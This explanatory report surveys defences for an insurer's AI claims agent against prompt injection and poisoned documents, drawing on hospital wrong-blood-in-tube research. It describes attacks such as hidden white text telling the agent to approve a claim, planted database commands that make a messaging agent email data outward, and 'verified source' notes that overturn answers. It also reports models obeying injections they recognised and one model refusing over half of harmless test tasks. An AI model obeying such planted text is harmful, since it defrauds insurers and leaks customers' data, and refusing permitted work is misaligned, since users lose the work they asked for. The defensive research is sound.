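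A low false-positive rate on NotInject isn't enough to recommend a detector either. Hashmi and colleagues built a larger system that also compares the user's request with what the email asks for. At its strict setting, it flagged seven of the 339 NotInject texts but caught only 2.3% of the 1,272 attacks in an NVIDIA collection. At a looser setting, it caught all the attacks but flagged 27.7% of NotInject. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, caught 75.2% of the attacks and flagged 1.5% of NotInject. However, the judge did worse than the larger system on BIPIA, with an F1 of 0.630 against 0.732.

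### What a probe learns

Probes that read a model's internal activity can also make this kind of mistake. Kale and Vishwanath tested probes on six open models working through AgentDojo's tasks. Developers usually train such a probe on runs that contain an attack, taking positive examples from just after the agent reads planted text and negative examples from other moments in the same runs. Planted text makes a tool output longer and tends to arrive at predictable points, so a probe can learn to recognise the length or timing instead of the injection.

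To test how far this shortcut could go, they built a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest output, and had no access to the text or the model. Its AUC was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the usual test barely distinguishes a probe from a classifier that doesn't use the content.

A fairer test compares each attack with the same point in the same task without the planted text. At the default threshold, the median probe flagged 80% of these clean cases, 98% of harmless notices laid out like an attack, and 90% of harmless instructions for human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

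Kale and Vishwanath then added clean moments and harmless look-alikes to the training data and used a slightly different classifier. The three rates fell to 17%, 11% and 33%. Training the new classifier on the old data gave rates of 59%, 95% and 81%, so the new data accounted for most of the improvement.

The false alarms add a lot of delay if each one triggers a slower check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that for every million tool outputs, of which 1% carry attacks, the original probe would trigger about 315,000 slower checks and the retrained one 74,000. At one second per check, the original probe would add 88 hours and the retrained one 21. Setting the threshold to flag only 1% of normal outputs removes most of this difference.

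At that stricter threshold, the retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the original. Most of this gain came from the new classifier. In applications that neither probe had seen in training, the retrained probe caught 82% and the original 80%. Better negative examples therefore reduced false alarms everywhere but barely improved detection in new applications.

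Training on the same data also cut the share of harmless documents that an ordinary text classifier mistook for attacks, from 81% to 4% of those that look like attacks. An insurer without access to its model's internals could therefore collect genuine documents that look like attacks and add them to a classifier's training data.

### Presence and success

The difference between an injection being present and succeeding also matters when reading a model's internal activity. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compares five ways of doing this on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two models. The attacks succeeded 800 times against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 569 times against Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

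The five methods measure different things:

- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction.
- An exposure probe predicts whether the latest tool result contained an injection.
- A role probe measures whether the model represents the document's text as if it came from someone with more authority.
- J-lens translates internal activity into words, which show what concepts the model has available.
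- PIShield is a classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.

The table gives each method's AUC for telling attacks from harmless inputs, separately for attacks that worked and attacks that failed.

| Method | Qwen: succeeded | Qwen: failed | Gemma: succeeded | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
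| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The first three methods detected successful attacks better than failed ones on both models. The last two detected failed attacks better, probably because a blatant injection is easy for a model both to recognise and to refuse, while a subtle one leaves less trace of recognition and influences the model more. On Gemma, J-lens could barely distinguish successful attacks from harmless inputs.

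The pattern could have other causes, since successful and failed attacks may also differ in length or wording. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, and adapted several methods from their original design. But BASIS, another experiment they cite, supports the same conclusion. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly, but its AUC for predicting which attacks would succeed was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained to predict success.

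Recognising an injection doesn't reliably stop a model from obeying it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites a study of 634 occasions when a probe correctly detected that Qwen3-8B had just read an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did not act defensively.

An insurer checking incoming claims wants to detect any planted instructions, because a claimant who hides them in a form deserves investigation even if the agent ignored them. Just before a payment, the insurer needs to catch attacks that have worked on the agent, and a score that responds mainly to failed attacks could miss one that is about to cost the insurer money.

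The signal a probe reads may also differ from whatever changes the agent's behaviour. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal states to see which changes prevented an attack. Changes at the planted text, or just before the agent acted, made attacks less successful, while changes at random positions had little effect. When they removed the part of the internal state linked to where text had come from, probes could still tell instructions from data. Changes that prevented attacks through one channel worked poorly against attacks through other channels. A developer with an accurate probe therefore can't assume that suppressing its signal would make the agent safe.

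### Agents with a single purpose

A detector has more evidence to use when an agent's job is narrower, because anything outside that job is suspicious. Wang, Xiao and colleagues built PVDetector for such agents. It checks for signs inside the model that a request violates the agent's restrictions, and it needs no examples of attacks. For a recipe assistant, the developers write 30 pairs of requests. Each pair has one request that the assistant should answer, such as how to make a cake, and one that it should decline, such as why people should recycle.

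At each layer of the model, the detector averages the differences between the two requests' hidden states to get a direction **v**. It then measures how far a new request's hidden state **h** lies along that direction:

score = (**h** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖.

Suppose **v** is (3, 4) in a model with only two numbers per layer. A request with the state (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, while one with the state (1, −0.5) scores (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2. The detector combines the scores from the layers that best separate the original pairs and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

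In tests on the recipe assistant with three models, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks of any type and flagged 0.34% to 2.68% of harmless requests. On a factory-monitoring agent that may read data but not change them, it missed no attacks but flagged 3.67% of harmless requests, although Wang and colleagues had set the threshold to flag at most 1% in a sample of 100. The direction has to suit the agent, because PVDetector missed 26.7% of one type of attack on Llama 3.1 when they used a direction from a trip planner to protect the recipe assistant.

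The tests were easier in some respects than screening an insurer's claims queue. Other AI models wrote the harmless requests, and the researchers kept only those the agent had accepted. The attacks came in the user's own request rather than in a document the agent opened while working on something else.

All of the attacks also involved actions outside the agent's purpose. PVDetector might detect white text instructing a claims agent to email a customer's file to a stranger, if the agent's restrictions forbid that. It has less to detect when the instruction is to approve the claim, because approving claims is part of the agent's job.

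## How can a false or misattributed document be caught when it looks normal?

The claim with inflated furniture prices contains no instructions, so even a perfect injection detector would pass it. Hospital laboratories face the same problem when a tube is full, fresh and neatly labelled but holds another patient's blood, an error known as *wrong blood in tube*. Looking at the tube can't reveal the error, so laboratories control how nurses collect blood and compare the results with other evidence about the patient.

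### How often the blood is someone else's

*Identification errors involving clinical laboratories* (2006) counted identification errors of all kinds at 120 institutions over five weeks. The laboratories caught 85% of the known errors before releasing results, and the rest affected 55 of every million tests. About one error in 18 led to an adverse event, usually an inconvenience without permanent harm. The 85% is probably too high, because nobody could count errors that were never found.

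Transfusion laboratories have better data because they can compare each patient's blood group with an earlier result. In *Electronic patient identification for sample labeling reduces wrong blood in tube errors*, Kaufman, Dinh and colleagues examined more than 1.6 million samples from 16 sites where staff identified patients without electronic help. One sample in 10,110 was known to contain the wrong blood. After adjusting for repeat samples and for mix-ups between people with the same blood group, they estimated the rate at one in 3,046.

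Researchers who search for hidden errors find many more. *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* (2024) describes a laboratory that tested the blood group of blood-count specimens carrying the same patient's label. Its normal procedures had identified 1.15 mislabelled samples per 1,000, but the tests found 3.17 discrepancies per 1,000. The latter rate is about ten times the transfusion estimate, perhaps because laboratories apply stricter labelling rules to transfusion samples. In tissue, *Rate of occult specimen provenance complications in routine clinical practice* reports that 0.26% of almost 13,000 prostate biopsies came entirely from a different patient.

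*Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors* (Dunbar and Kaufman, 2022) covers 331 cases from 11 countries, all discovered before a transfusion. In half, the nurse drew blood from the right patient but attached the wrong label. In nearly all the others, the nurse labeled the tube for the intended patient but drew blood from someone else. Testing revealed 58% of the errors, mostly because the blood group differed from the patient's earlier record. Staff found another 25% by reviewing samples and paperwork, and the ward reported 12%.

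Comparing a sample's blood group with the patient's earlier record fails if the two patients share a blood group or if there is no earlier record. Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy describe 992 wrong-blood near misses reported to the British transfusion safety scheme in 2025. Laboratories missed 49 of them for these reasons, and these errors were often found only when a doctor reviewed the results.

### Preventing the mix-up

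The simplest safeguard is for one person to identify the patient, draw the blood and label the tube at the bedside without interruption, but staff often don't do this. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) cites an observational study in which staff failed to identify patients according to guidelines in up to 16% of blood draws. When they labelled tubes after the draw, they did so away from the patient nearly a third of the time.

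Many hospitals therefore use barcodes: the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the tube, and an alarm sounds if they don't match. At sites with electronic identification, Kaufman and colleagues estimated one wrong-blood error in 14,606 samples, about a fifth of the manual rate. But NHSBT's British *2022 audit of blood sample collection report* found that sites with electronic labelling had half as many mislabelled samples but no fewer wrong-blood incidents. Few sites in the audit had such systems, and hospitals that buy them may differ in other ways, so neither comparison is enough to determine how much barcodes help.

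Staff can also work around the scanner. Dunbar and Kaufman describe nurses scanning wristbands that weren't attached to the patient, or drawing blood separately from the scan. The system then confirms only that a wristband matches a tube, not that the blood inside came from that patient.

A small labelling fault can be a sign of a larger one. Kaufman and colleagues estimated that one in 28 samples rejected for labelling errors contained the wrong blood, based on 2,844 rejected samples tested by 18 laboratories. That is about a hundred times the ordinary manual rate, which supports strict refusal. Karcher and Lehman's finding that 39% of relabelled specimens came from the wrong patient also supports it.

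For a patient with no earlier record, a laboratory can ask for a second sample. This caught 38 of Dunbar and Kaufman's 331 errors. It works only if someone identifies the patient again before the second draw. In two cases, staff had filled both tubes at the same time, so any mistake about the patient's identity would have affected both. Comparing samples can also show that the older one was wrong, as it often did in 58 of the British cases.

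### Ten years at a Taiwanese hospital

*Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2016) covers a 3,800-bed hospital from 2005 to 2014. Identification errors fell from 1,023 among 2.0 million specimens to 58 among 3.8 million, a 97% reduction in the rate. The table compares the years before and after each measure.

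| Measure | Department | Errors per 100,000 before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on relabelling replaceable specimens, 2006 | Emergency | 103.4 | 24.6 | 76% |
| Same ban, 2006 | Wards | 54.6 | 28.0 | 49% |
| Barcode identification, 2007 | Emergency | 15.1 | 3.3 | 78% |
| Automatic labels and insurance-card checks, 2009 | Outpatients | 1.2 | 0.7 | 43% |
| Barcode identification, 2010–2011 | Wards | 16.4 | 11.2 | 32% |

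The outpatient change could be due to chance. The other changes are too large for that, but the study had no comparison hospital, and staff also received training during those years. On the wards, the error rate fell 41%, from 28.0 to 16.4 per 100,000, between the first year of the relabelling ban and the year before barcodes arrived. That fall happened without any new measure on the wards, and it is larger than the fall after the barcodes.

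The hospital's large increase in outpatient specimens, which had always had few errors, explains little of the improvement by 2014. If each department had kept its 2005 error rate, the 2014 specimens would have produced about 1,295 errors instead of 58.

A bigger reservation is that most of the fall appears to have been in errors visible at reception. In 2006, 59% of the errors were unlabelled tubes, 36% were mismatches between tube and request, and 5% were wrong blood. By 2014, wrong blood made up 64%, or about 37 of the 58 errors. Ning and colleagues give no total for 2006, but their other figures suggest 500 to 600 errors, including 25 to 30 cases of wrong blood. Allowing for the growth in specimens, the recorded rate of wrong-blood errors may have fallen by no more than a third. More alert staff could have found a larger share of these errors, which would hide some improvement. Even so,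 the evidence that the measures work is much weaker for errors that look normal than for those visible at reception, and it doesn't support Ning and colleagues' conclusion that the measures can prevent "most, if not all" identification errors. In 2014, the laboratory missed 78% of the wrong-blood errors, which other health staff later discovered.

### Comparing a result with the last one

A *delta check* compares a patient's new result with the previous one and holds the new result for review if the change is too large. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, calculate the limit from the ordinary variation caused by measurement imprecision (CVₐ) and natural fluctuation within a healthy person (CVᵢ).

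limit = *k* × √2 × √(CVₐ² + CVᵢ²)

The √2 allows for variation in both results, and setting *k* to 2.58 gives a limit that ordinary variation should exceed only 1% of the time. For creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function, CVₐ is 4.59% and CVᵢ is 5.95%. The limit is therefore 2.58 × √2 × √(4.59² + 5.95²), or about 27.4%. If a patient's creatinine rises from 0.90 to 1.20 milligrams per decilitre, the 33% change exceeds the limit and the laboratory holds the result.

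However, a flagged change may simply mean that the patient is ill. This limit flagged 8.2% of repeat creatinine results from inpatients at Hong and colleagues' hospital in Seoul, while the hospital's existing limits, a rise of 50% or a fall of 36%, flagged 2.1%. When Hong and colleagues ignored changes between two normal results, alerts fell to 7.1%, but this rule would release the result in the example and miss any mix-up between two people with healthy kidneys.

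Very few delta alerts are caused by patient misidentification. Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, followed 4,505 episodes of testing with delta alerts at 49 laboratories and found mislabelling in only 12 (0.3%). Most alerts reflected real changes in the patient from illness, treatment or transfusion.

Comparing several measurements together works better. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, trained models on the differences between successive blood counts. They simulated errors by swapping results between patients on the same ward on the same day. The most useful measurements were the average size of the red cells and the variation in their size, which differ between people but stay fairly steady within one person.

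The best model had an AUC of 0.979, but if one sample in 200 contained the wrong blood and the model caught 80% of those, at most about 19% of its alerts would be correct. That may be enough for clinical use. In an interview about a similar model, Clinical Chemistry's *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood*, researchers at a Philadelphia children's hospital say their clinical colleagues wanted about 20% of alerts to be correct.

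*A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of "Wrong Blood…"* (2023) reports a live trial that came closer to showing what such a model adds. A hospital laboratory applied the model to 38,187 blood counts that had already passed its routine checks. Each week, staff investigated the five most suspicious samples by testing blood group and other red-cell markers. Of the 110 samples investigated, 12 contained the wrong person's blood. These errors would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and reviewing five samples a week took little work.

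### False documents without instructions

An insurer's agent might search the web for the price of a sofa and find a page that wrongly lists it at £2,400 instead of £1,200. The false sentence has the same form as a true one. Instruction detectors check for text meant to direct the system, so they would miss this page, which only supplies a price. The agent would then carry out the insurer's task using the wrong figure.

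Researchers have spent several years studying *knowledge poisoning*, in which an attacker plants such pages in a collection that an AI system searches. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker needs only the ability to add documents to the collection. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the user's question, although the attack works best when the attacker can predict the question.

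*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) groups the defences by whether they operate while the system searches, when it ranks the results, when it writes the answer, or afterwards, when someone traces a wrong answer to its source. Some of these defences control where the material comes from, and others compare it with something else.

### What a signature proves

*Provenance* is the record of where a document came from and who has handled it. A digital signature can protect part of that record. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result, and changing a single digit in the file makes the check fail. For photographs and other media, the camera or editing program can attach *content credentials*, a signed record of how it made or changed the file.

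From a valid signature, the insurer would know that an invoice came from the holder of the repair firm's key and that nobody altered it afterwards. The insurer would still not know whether the firm did the work or charged a fair price. Likewise, a camera can attach genuine credentials to a photograph of a screen that displays a fake picture. The same problem arises when the nurse scans a loose wristband, since the electronic record is correct but no longer corresponds to the patient. Signatures are still useful against invoices forged in a real firm's name. But many honest claimants will send unsigned documents, so an insurer that refused them all would turn away a lot of good claims.

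The insurer's software should record whether a document passed the check, because a model may accept a claim of verification written in the document itself. A claimant could write "figures verified by assessor" on a form that no assessor has seen. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of initially correct answers, and more authoritative wording had more effect.

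### Trusted sources and independent records

An insurer can restrict its agent to chosen sources, such as a licensed price database, or rank reliable sources higher without excluding the rest. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests ranking by adding a reliability score to each document's relevance score. This reduced the retrieval of adversarial documents in a collection of 120 health documents. The collection is too small to show how well the method would work on the open web. Someone would first have to rate the sources there, and an accurate page from an unknown shop would rank low.

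Checking claims against reliable sources can also make a model reject true ones. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) asked Llama 3.3-70B to write articles based on true and false claims. When the system first looked for evidence in reliable sources, the model wrote far fewer articles about false claims but became much more cautious about true ones. Similarly, a model could reject an honest claim for a sofa because the sofa is missing from the price database.

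The closest the insurer can come to a delta check is to compare a claim with records the claimant didn't supply. The blood-count models suggest comparing facts that stay stable for one customer but differ between customers. A repair firm's bank account is a better test of identity than its invoice total, which changes with every job. Honest firms do change banks, though, and the delta-check figures suggest that most mismatches will have innocent explanations, so a phone call is a better first response than a refusal. Staff should call a number already on file, because a forger may have put their own on the invoice.

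No one should resolve a mismatch by editing the older record to fit. Rosa and colleagues describe a midwife who registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another woman with the same name and year of birth. The midwife noticed that the full dates of birth differed, assumed a clerical error and changed the record. The laboratory discovered the mix-up only because the blood groups didn't match. An insurer's AI agent with permission to update customer details could make the same mistake much faster.

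Checking a document against other records catches fraud less easily than mix-ups. If a tube is accidentally filled with another patient's blood, the result will often differ from the patient's earlier samples because nobody chose the blood to match. A fraudulent claimant, however, can choose a sofa price just below the level that triggers a review. Price lists limit how much the claimant can gain, but they can't show whether the sofa existed.

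### Answering from several documents

An agent that reads five pages about a sofa's price can combine them so that no single page decides the answer. Suppose three honest pages give £1,180, £1,200 and £1,220, and two false ones give £2,400. The mean is £1,680, but the median is £1,220, one of the honest prices. With three false pages and two honest ones, the median would be £2,400.

For answers in words, *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes an earlier method called RobustRAG, which divides retrieved passages into groups, has a model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A false passage can affect only its own group's answer. Adding more agents doesn't give the same protection if they all read the same passages, because they may repeat and amplify the same falsehood. *Cordon-MAS* instead converts the text into structured claims before any agent can act on it. This removes persuasive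 wording but doesn't by itself correct a false price.

Overlapping groups give less protection. In the default test for *PRA-RAG* (2026), a system retrieves eight texts, one of them false, and draws several samples of three. The false text appears in 37.5% of the possible samples. With two false texts, 64% of the possible samples would contain at least one. If one false text is enough to mislead the model, most samples would be unreliable even though three-quarters of the texts are true.

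Quan and colleagues look for disagreement inside a separate model. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the model's internal state for the question alone, then for the question with each document, and subtract the first from the second.
2. Subtract the average of these differences, which removes what the documents share because they are about the same topic.
3. Find the geometric median of what remains. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents, and like an ordinary median it resists a minority of extreme values.
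4. Discard documents that lie far from this point or from their nearest neighbours, and pass on no more than half of the original set.

They report low attack success rates on three sets of questions, even when attackers knew how the method worked. They also argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the model that an attacker can't erase by rewording the claim. But their proof assumes that false documents are a minority and that the model represents them differently from true ones. Because the method measures disagreement with the majority, it could also discard the only page with an up-to-date price when the others are old.

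It also discards good documents by design. When the system retrieves ten documents and two are false, it passes on at most five, so it drops at least three of the eight true ones. That matters little if all eight give the same price, but it matters more if only one mentions that the sofa came in two sizes.

Every method that relies on a majority is less reliable when sources only look independent. If three pages each have a 10% chance of being false and their errors are independent, all three will be false one time in 1,000. If one person wrote all three, they could all be false one time in ten. Quan and colleagues warn that attackers can write several false documents that agree with one another, and honest websites also copy from each other. The insurer should therefore count owners or original sources, where it can identify them, instead of pages. The burst-pipe claimant may send a photograph,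 a handwritten inventory and a signed statement that all agree on the price of the sofa, but the shop's sales record would be stronger evidence than all three.

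## Can an agent stay safe when a hostile document gets through?

Detectors and source checks both miss some hostile documents, so an insurer must also limit what its agent can do after reading one. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives these limits priority over keeping hostile text out. He compares a language model to a *confused deputy*, a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers for the outsider. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable". A developer should therefore assume that whoever controls a document can use any tool the agent has. The claims agent can look up policies, write to claimants and make small payments, so the insurer has to consider what a dishonest claimant could do with those tools.

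### Marking text and ranking instructions

The simplest measures try to make the model less likely to obey the document, without changing the agent's tools. The insurer's software can wrap each claim form in tags, put an unusual symbol between its words, or repeat the handler's request after the form. Wang and colleagues describe versions that vary the markers so attackers can't predict them, and one that makes the model quote its original instructions before following them. David C says marking makes attacks harder, but the model still decides what to do with the marked text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, so a well-written injection may influence them more than the tags around it.

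Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should not follow commands that appear in a document. During training, developers give the model documents with planted commands and reward it for ignoring them and finishing the user's task. A model that had learned this perfectly would read the white text on the claim form as information from the claimant and would not obey it. Nothing outside the model enforces the ranking, so developers have to measure how often the model violates it.

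The failure rate depends heavily on the agent's job and on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost always succeed, so the model probably resisted some attacks consistently and not others.

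In a coding test from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, cited by Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attackers had 200 attempts per scenario. Their success rate was 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Both rates were higher than the 0% reported for Opus 4.6 in coding, perhaps because the tests differed. Anthropic's summary of the card says that the related model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside injection benchmark by Gray Swan, but was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 across tests of malicious attacks on agents. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, so these rates may already be out of date.

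TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when attacks were typed directly into a chat, but higher rates when they arrived through tools and external content. A claim form reaches an insurer's agent as external content, so the results for typed attacks are of little use to the insurer.

### Fixing the plan before reading

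Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025) expect training and detection to remain unreliable. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the rest of the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The table applies their six designs to the insurer.

| Design | In the claims agent | What hostile text can still do |
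|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the claim form, and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool's output |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens the claim | Change the wording of a planned letter or the amount of a planned payment |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and returns only a number, and ordinary code adds the numbers up | Give a false number for its own invoice |
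| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another with no tools reads the documents | Change the values that the planned actions use |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses separate models to read documents | Change those values, unless further rules check them |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database search | Affect the search, but not the wording of the reply |

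The action selector is the safest of these designs, but it can't process a claim because it never uses a document's contents. The map-reduce design can, and an attacker gains very little from injecting text into it. White text saying that an invoice totals £2,000 gains the claimant no more than printing £2,000 on the invoice would. The insurer still has to catch the false total by checking price lists and other records, as it would with any false document.

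Designs that restrict actions also do more to keep information private. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 16 defences that work on the agent's actions or structure protect confidential data, compared with only two of the 25 that work on the text or the model.

### One task in CaMeL

The dual-LLM design doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data the agent uses. Suppose a claims handler asks the agent to find the repair firm's email address in the latest claim and send the firm a copy of the policy. The planning model never reads the claim, so white text can't make it add a payment. But the reading model has to extract the address, and white text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the customer's policy to the attacker, even though its plan hasn't changed.

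Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap. Its name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". A *capability* here is a tag on a piece of data that records where it came from and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system through a request to email a reminder to someone whose address is in an earlier message. He had proposed the dual-LLM design himself in 2023. The insurer's task would run in much the same way:

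1. The planning model receives the handler's request and descriptions of the tools, but no documents. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the claim, extract the firm's address, fetch the policy, email the policy to the address.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It opens the claim and tags the contents as coming from an outsider.
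3. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the claim and must return an email address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model, and tags it as derived from the claim.
4. The interpreter fetches the policy and tags it with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against the insurer's rules. If the address is not one the insurer trusts, it blocks the email or asks the handler to approve it.

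The white text may still make the reading model return a false address in step 3, but the address keeps its tag, so the check in step 5 can stop the email. The reading model's job is also simple enough for a small model on the insurer's own computers. If the insurer runs it there, the company that supplies the planning model would never receive the claimants' documents.

### What planted text can still do

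*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the program fixes every possible sequence of tool calls before any untrusted text arrives. Planted text can't add a call, but it can still influence which of the planned paths the program takes, which the paper calls *branch steering*.

Branch steering matters a great deal to the insurer, because the white text in its example is an instruction to approve the claim. A claims-handling program has to contain a line such as "if the policy covers the damage, pay; otherwise, refer to staff". The reading model supplies the facts for that decision, and planted text can change them, so an attacker can trigger the payment already in the plan without adding a new one.

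CaMeL's rules about data could stop this by blocking every payment that depends on a claimant's document, but that would block every legitimate payment too. The insurer needs narrower rules, such as requiring the account number to come from its own records and a person to approve any amount above a limit. A claimant could then still use white text to get a small undeserved payment, but could not redirect someone else's payment.

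The same rules would pass the claim with inflated furniture prices if the total were under the limit. CaMeL would correctly tag the prices as the claimant's figures, but they would still be false. A false price on a web page could corrupt the agent's valuation in the same way.

The tags can also be wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a criticism by Garby, Gordon and Sands, who found that the interpreter can miss a dependency that runs through a condition. Suppose a program sets the decision to "pay" and changes it to "refer" only if the reading model reports a problem. If white text makes the reading model report none, the program skips the line that changes the decision, and "pay" may keep its trusted tag even though it depends on what the claimant wrote. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the restricted Python with a simpler language built for security, which would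 make such dependencies easier to analyse.

### Passing text between agents

An insurer might use one agent to read claims and another to write to customers. Protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the pair. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents on GPT-5.2, where a coordinator got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The summary, which the coordinator's program pasted into its request, contained a command that the researchers had planted in the database. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it also emailed the details to an outside address.

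They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any such hierarchy of agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output, which it identifies by tags that stay attached to the data.

### The cost in unfinished work

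Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions by dividing the tools in AgentDojo's 97 tasks among specialist agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attack cases for each model and version, and also ran the tasks without attacks. They set no rules about data, so the results cover only the protection from fixing the plan.

| Model | Attacks succeeding: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL on each agent | Attacks: multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL on each agent | Tasks: multi-CaMeL |
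|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 but halved the work the model completed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a much more favourable account, describing CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Dividing the work among several agents may explain part of the difference.

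With GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 13 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is immune, since the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested. Flash Lite's low attack success rate isn't evidence of resistance either, since a model that completes only 28% of ordinary tasks may also fail at the attacker's tasks.

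Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks, so its results are hard to interpret. On the other 45, CaMeL reduced its completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less performance with CaMeL. Results from a second benchmark, with 112 feasible tasks about industrial equipment, only partly support this. GPT-5.5 lost 5 points, but Fable 5 lost 21, more than GPT-4.1's 17.

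Most of the failures occurred because the program had to be written before anyone knew what the data would contain. If a claim form mentions a second policy with another insurer, an ordinary agent can decide to look it up, but CaMeL can't unless the program allowed for it. Fixed programs also failed to catch substituted data. When one agent couldn't find what the task required, it sometimes returned data for a nearby date or a different machine, and the program used it anyway. An insurer's program could use the wrong day's weather record in the same way.

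Rules about data can also block legitimate tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran a single CaMeL agent on AgentDojo with its rules switched on, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 97 tasks, 49 succeeded and 22 failed because the program didn't do what the user wanted. The rules blocked the other 26, all of which were false rejections because the test included no injections.

CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as "no payment until a handler has approved the claim", which CaMeL's checks on individual tool calls can't easily express. In a simulated security centre, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed those plans to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that the two methods cover different faults and doesn't measure how well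 CaMeL does its own job. Checking early also avoids running a long plan that would fail at its last step.

### Simpler permission rules

An insurer can get much of this protection without a custom interpreter. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A claimant may see their own policy and submit documents, but may not read another customer's file or approve a payment. An agent that has opened the claimant's form should have the same limits until it starts afresh.

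Unlike CaMeL's fixed plan, this rule would stop the white text from making the agent approve the claim. It would also stop the agent from approving honest claims. The agent could still extract the figures and draft a recommendation, but the insurer would need separate code or an employee to make the payment.

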